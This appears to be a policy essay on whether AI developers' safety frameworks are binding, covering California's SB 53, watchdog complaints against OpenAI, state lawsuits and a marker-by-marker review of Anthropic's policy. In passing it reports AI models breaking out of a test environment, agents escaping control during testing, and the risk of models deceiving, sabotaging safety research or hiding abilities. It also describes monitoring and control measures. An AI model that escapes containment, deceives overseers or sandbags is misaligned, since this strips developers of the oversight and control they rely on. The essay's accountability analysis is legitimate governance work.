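| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Share safety information with government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
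| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which the market already rewards, as Wang and colleagues point out. Far fewer could show that they had given their safety teams enough resources or authority, which costs money and doesn't help sell products.

Protection of the models' weights had the lowest average, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Companies have a partial excuse for disclosing little here, because describing their security in detail may help thieves. That excuse doesn't apply to the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, since outsiders must know about a reward to be motivated by it. Companies averaged only 34% on that commitment, and eight scored zero.

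The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-made images and audio, is somewhat inflated because companies that made no such models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, which is still good.

The pattern of scores also fits the idea that reputation matters. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which are among the most closely watched companies in AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. But large companies also publish more, and the first companies to sign may already have been doing many of these things. Wang and colleagues couldn't compare the companies' conduct with what it would have been without the pledges. They recommend that companies publish a progress report, perhaps six months after making such commitments, partly to show whether the commitments changed what they did.

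Vague wording was a problem here too. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%) before discussing the rest. If two careful readers disagree on a quarter of the answers, a company accused of breaking a promise can often find a defence.

### How law turns a promise into a duty

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on advanced AI in 2024 and then convened experts to propose a policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Under the resulting approach, known as "trust but verify", the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust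 but Verify*. New York and Illinois have similar schemes.

The law's main duties apply to AI developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Each must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it covers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 works out to $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone will rarely justify delaying a major model. The law probably matters more because it lets officials investigate, and because an official finding would be harder to dismiss than a campaign group's complaint.

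The EU's code of practice calls for a similar document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what one might look like, with sample wording and placeholders that any company can copy for free. This should help companies that want to comply, but it also lets a company produce a respectable-looking framework with little effort.

### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for California's law just before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and the risk of AI sabotaging its developer or escaping control. In the announcement, Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy".

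The law requires a company to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law. The pledge to pause, which was the promise that competition was most likely to break, was in the other document, so the law did not protect it. In the same announcement, Anthropic had welcomed the law for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified, but it was referring to "achievable transparency practices", such as publishing frameworks and system cards.

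Anthropic has some reason to keep two documents, because lawyers would probably cut the most ambitious sentences from the voluntary policy if each one could lead to a fine. Some later parts of the voluntary policy also overlap with legal requirements. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports look broadly consistent with the quarterly reports that California requires and the safety reports in the EU code.

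But Anthropic earned much of its reputation from the voluntary policy, which is the one it can most easily change. Someone who hears that California requires companies to follow their frameworks might well assume that the requirement covers everything in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The first public test of the California law came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

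Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied, but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found that this model could not. It had explained this reading in the safety report published with the model.

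OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to cause trouble by itself. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world in completing tasks on its own. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

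The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Three months later, OpenAI published its separate Frontier Governance Framework. The complaint may not have been the reason, because OpenAI was also preparing for European rules.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the new framework as well. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and added that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation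 of its safety work.

The September complaint is stronger than the February one because it depends less on interpretation: anyone can check whether a system card lists a risk tier. OpenAI can say that it assessed these models under the older framework, and it took expensive precautions with Astra. But the Midas Project says that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, and OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment that July. The missing tiers may therefore reflect a gap in the risk assessment as well as in the paperwork.

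Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the first alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because companies choose the rules themselves and can change them. Neither complaint has led to a publicly known legal penalty. After the February complaint, OpenAI released two more major models without publishing the assessments it had promised in May, so any embarrassment was not enough to make it careful about its own commitments.

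OpenAI has changed its position on the law itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025 but said in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack, that California should go further. The change could be a sincere response to the hack, but one expert told Fortune that stricter rules could also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

### The attorneys general

Older laws may prove a bigger threat to companies that exaggerate their safety. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its attorney general accused the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits.

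In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) say the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. Most of the examples concern ChatGPT users, especially children, and involve suicide, violence and bad medical advice. These harms are quite different from the catastrophic risks in a safety framework. But the states also cite the Hugging Face hack, and accuse OpenAI of putting up a façade of safety. One of their examples is an unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research.

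In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its resources to support the team that Jan Leike co-led, but Leike later complained that the team struggled to get computing power. A private plaintiff in Hawaii has also sued to make OpenAI restore the commitment and follow its own safety framework, according to Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The pledge probably helped OpenAI with recruitment and publicity, but it has become evidence against the company in several courts.

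OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that all the alleged incidents may predate a version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

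These suits could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under California's AI law, which is capped at $1 million per violation. In August, Meta settled similar claims from nearly every state for $18 billion. OpenAI may still win, or settle for much less.

California's own suit, filed in mid-November, deals more directly with how OpenAI develops its models. Attorney General Bonta had subpoenaed the company at the end of September over the Hugging Face hack. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring its models and testing them in secure environments were misleading, and that the company broke its own internal policies. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with little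 more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

The cover of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not its AI law, Senate Bill 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the case could still involve Senate Bill 53. But California evidently didn't need an AI law to treat a company's safety assurances as potentially misleading.

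Lawsuits over safety claims could make companies say less about safety, as could criticism of broken promises. California's nuisance claim partly avoids this problem because it concerns the danger from OpenAI's testing, regardless of what the company said about it, so a company can't escape that kind of claim by publishing a vaguer policy.

California has also used a legal commitment that OpenAI made long before anyone wrote a safety framework. OpenAI began as a charity, so when it restructured in 2025, Attorney General Bonta had the power to make sure that it used its charitable assets for their intended purpose. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said that he had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". About a year later, he sued OpenAI for putting growth ahead of safety. The charity's legal status made the company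 negotiate, but by the state's own account the concessions didn't fix its conduct.

### When reputation binds

A promise made for reputation is most likely to bind a company if outsiders can show a breach without inside information. The missing risk tiers nearly meet this condition, but the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex do not, because OpenAI could answer that its own rule was ambiguous.

People also have to care at the time, as they did about Astra but mostly did not about late model cards. Lawsuits can partly make up for public indifference, because a state's lawyers can invoke a 2023 pledge that most people never heard of.

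The people who notice a breach need some power over the company, or the support of someone who has it. The Midas Project can't delay a release or impose a fine, so it depends on the attorney general, customers or OpenAI's staff to act on its complaints. The company must also be unable to avoid accountability by saying nothing or writing vaguely. California's AI law prevents silence but does much less to prevent vague writing.

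Even if all these conditions hold, a company will tend to break a promise when keeping it would cost more than the penalty for breaking it. Embarrassment may be enough to make a company publish a test result, accept an outside review or delay a release by a few weeks. It is much less likely to make a company stop for a year while its rivals continue, so a pledge to do that needs a penalty far larger than bad press or a $1 million fine.

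## How can an outsider tell a binding framework from a reputational one?

Anyone can look for risk tiers in a system card, so the Midas Project could show that OpenAI had left them out. Most promises in safety frameworks are harder to check, but an outsider can still learn a lot from certain features of the text if they also look at what the company has done since publishing it.

### The 2024 rubric

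*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI, 2024) proposed seven criteria for grading these documents, at a time when only four companies had published one. It warned that companies might engage in "safety washing" by overstating how good their frameworks were.

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
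| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment |
| Can outsiders confirm both? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Each criterion has several indicators, 21 in all. To grade compliance, for example, a grader asks who is responsible for the framework, whether staff have reasons to follow it, and who checks that they do. To grade empowerment, the grader asks whether those staff have enough time and money, and whether the product team can interfere with them.

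The grades run from A, the "gold standard", to F. A C means the framework gets the core right but has notable room for improvement. Experts could give the grades in a survey or a Delphi study, where they discuss their reasons at a workshop and can then revise their grades. Auditors with access to confidential documents would learn more, but only if the company cooperated. Alaga and colleagues admit that the grades would depend heavily on judgement and that few people have the expertise to give them.

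The rubric has gaps that matter more now than in 2024. Alaga and colleagues give credit for updating a framework but have no indicator for whether an update weakened it or whether the company announced the change. They also don't ask about competitor clauses. They treat a company's record mainly as evidence of competence, so it gets no particular credit for keeping a promise that hurt the company.

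A company that promises very little can easily meet its commitments, so scoring frameworks on feasibility lets it make up some of the marks it loses for credibility. Feasibility is still worth assessing, as Anthropic's later trouble with its own security requirements shows.

### What to look for

A capability threshold binds a company more tightly if outsiders could tell that a model had crossed it, for instance by repeating a published test. If only the company's staff can tell, the company decides when its commitments take effect. But a threshold that is easy to check may measure the wrong thing, as xAI's multiple-choice biology limits probably did.

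An outsider can then check the verbs. "We will not release the model" is a promise, while "we may delay release" describes an option the company always had. A company can also use a firm verb to promise a weak action, such as reviewing the situation.

Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The framework is more likely to be binding if that person isn't responsible for revenue or launch dates, and can stop a launch instead of just advising against it. Job titles are a poor guide to independence, since even a safety committee is less independent if all its members hold shares in the company.

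Outside verification is worth most when the evaluator can publish whatever it finds. METR's work on Anthropic's models between September and November 2026 shows how much the terms can vary:

- In September, METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, such as the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days of access for a few tests of its own.
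- In October, Anthropic could veto or redact the work of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.
- In November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. This was also when Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

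Readers therefore lost the most information under the terms that looked better, probably because the November team had seen far more secret material than the October reviewers, who had seen only the internal Risk Report. An outsider should check both what the company was allowed to remove and what it did remove. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a short statement on whether redactions affected the conclusions. But such a statement can't reveal a criticism that an evaluator softened before the company saw it.

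The rules for changing a framework matter because a company can escape any other promise in it by rewriting the text. Holden Karnofsky concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", although it could always revise its policy. Good rules would include advance notice, a marked-up copy, reasons, and a ban on loosening a threshold when a model is close to it. Such a ban could keep a bad threshold in place, so it might need an exception that requires an outside body's approval. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 while it suspected that Astra had crossed the top threshold. Loosening a rule is riskiest at that point, but the company also learns most then about whether the rule works.

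A competitor clause weakens a framework less if the company must show evidence about its rivals, get independent approval, and restore its safeguards when the rivals improve theirs. A framework without such a clause is not necessarily more binding, because the company may rewrite it when a rival pulls ahead.

Money and staff matter because safeguards take time to build. If a company hasn't funded and staffed them early enough, it will have to break its promise or delay a model. A budget in the framework is a good sign, but OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research shows why outsiders should also ask what the company spent.

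The most persuasive evidence that a framework is binding is a record of the company keeping its promises when doing so went against its commercial interests. This evidence is also the least available, because many companies have never had a model dangerous enough to test those promises.

### Anthropic's policy, marker by marker

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a fair test of these markers, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it the highest grade of any framework in July 2026. Version 3.4 took effect that month, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy's most important promises depend on the threshold for automating AI research, so the quotations below mostly concern that threshold.

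| Marker | Anthropic's wording | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable trigger | "observe or expect double the rate of progress" | Weak, because it depends on internal data and forecasts |
| Firm action | "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Firm, but only in two competitive situations |
| Separate decision-maker | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" | Weak |
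| Outside verification | Reviewers "will not be restricted in what they can publish", apart from confidential information | Strong, when the review is compulsory |
| Rules for changes | New version public "prior to or on its effective date" | Mixed |
| Limits on competitor clause | "explicit approval" by the board and the trust | Fairly strong |
| Money and staff | "allocation of sufficient resources" | Weak, because it gives no figures |
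| Costly compliance | Depends on conduct | Mixed |

On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its prospectus that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the two statements are compatible, since Mythos 5.2 could fall short of the threshold while Anthropic expects its research as a whole to reach it.

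It is unclear what Anthropic now has to do. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, Anthropic could argue that no review is due. A stricter reader could reply that an expected doubling counts under the policy's definition. The promise to delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead also covers a model that it "will imminently develop". If the readings conflict, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation".

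Even an outsider with excellent access would struggle to check whether the trigger had been met. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of 2 is well inside that range, and METR's baseline may differ from those in the policy. Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met when it could have pointed to the uncertainty, although a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such information.

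A reader also can't tell from the word "will" how firm a promise is. For models that can automate research, Anthropic writes that it "will" reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. But a footnote describes this part of the policy as "an overview" of commitments from elsewhere, and some of them match non-binding goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

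The chief executive, who shares the final decision, also runs the business. The policy does provide some internal checks. Staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report if a comparison with rivals "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead, but the policy doesn't specify who judges whether it does.

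Anthropic has to record changes to the policy, and it has published a marked-up copy of each revision since February. But it doesn't have to give notice, and no rule stops it from loosening a threshold that a model is about to cross. It raised the threshold for automated research on 8 July. METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic explained the revision and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It declared the threshold met four months later, so the change can't have postponed its duties for long.

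Anthropic's record is also mixed. It adopted new filters in May 2025 despite their cost and held back general releases in November 2026. But it disclosed in its August Risk Report that its bioweapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). In its current policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" protections that include such filters, but it allows exemptions for trusted users, so whether this was a breach depends partly on whether the contractors qualified. Outsiders know about the gap because Anthropic reported it, as the policy requires when safeguards depart noticeably from what an earlier Risk Report described.

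Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but hadn't, and that it should at least ask for one next time. The next report is due by February 2027. If Anthropic treats an outside review of that report as compulsory, it will have accepted the stricter reading of its own threshold.

### A strict text without a dangerous model

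G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, would do well on several markers. Its framework sets conditions for halting both release and development, and promises yearly outside audits. One of its thresholds, quoted by METR, is a model that could help someone with "only introductory biology experience" develop a biological weapon. But G42 isn't one of the leading developers. If it never trains a model that comes near that threshold, the strict wording will never require it to halt anything.

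Similarly, Magic's policy commits the company to developing detailed tests for dangerous abilities "prior to deploying frontier coding models", so it can keep the promise without developing any tests, as long as it doesn't deploy such a model.

Anthropic's first policy is a better-documented false positive. In 2023, an outsider using these markers would have rated its pledge to pause highly because the pledge specified a firm action and a narrow exception. The pledge never required a pause while it was in force, and Anthropic dropped it when its leaders thought it might soon require a long one.

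Outsiders can partly correct for this by separating promises that require a company to act now from those that depend on a future model. G42's promise of audits is in the first group, and a published audit report would be much better evidence that the company's framework is binding than its conditions for halting development.

### A loose text with careful practice

The markers can also make a company look worse than it is. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the reviewer complains that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's leaders also make the final decisions. Someone who read only the framework in 2025 would have had little reason to expect OpenAI to stop training a valuable model, as it did in August 2026.

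OpenAI's safeguards were also more detailed in practice than its critics found them to be in the text. It encrypted the copies of Astra saved during training and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. When OpenAI released Astra, it was already using tools to monitor all customer use of the model for misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic has also gone beyond what its policy requires. In May 2026, METR published its critical review of the February Risk Report, although the policy didn't require a review at that point. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed in the updated review. A reader who looked only at the policy's review requirements would have missed this.

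This kind of false negative may not last, because a company can abandon a practice more easily than a published rule. Outsiders should therefore record the date of each piece of evidence and check again when the company changes its leaders, finances or framework.

### Why a profile is better than a score

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, because good marks on minor points can hide a failure on an important one. A framework that got an F for credibility and robustness and an A on the other five criteria wouldn't keep anyone safe, even if the company followed it perfectly. But if an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0, its average would be 25 ÷ 7, or about 3.6, which is closer to a B than a C.

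They suggest that graders who want a total could multiply the weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. This fixes the problem of the two Fs, because a zero for effectiveness makes the total zero. But the weights wouldn't affect the ranking, because doubling the weight on effectiveness would double every company's total. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader could instead square its score.

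A profile can also mark an item "unclear". People disagree about whether Anthropic has to commission an outside review of its next Risk Report, and half a mark would hide that dispute by suggesting a partial obligation. Different readers also need different parts of the profile. A lawmaker may care most about which promises the company can rewrite, while someone considering a job there may care more about who can stop a launch.

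None of the markers can prove a company's motive. A company that cares only about its image may write strict rules and follow them while people are watching, and a sincere one may fail to follow its rules because it lacks money or has misjudged the technology. A company that takes its promises seriously may also make fewer of them, and so score badly on the markers that depend on firm wording.
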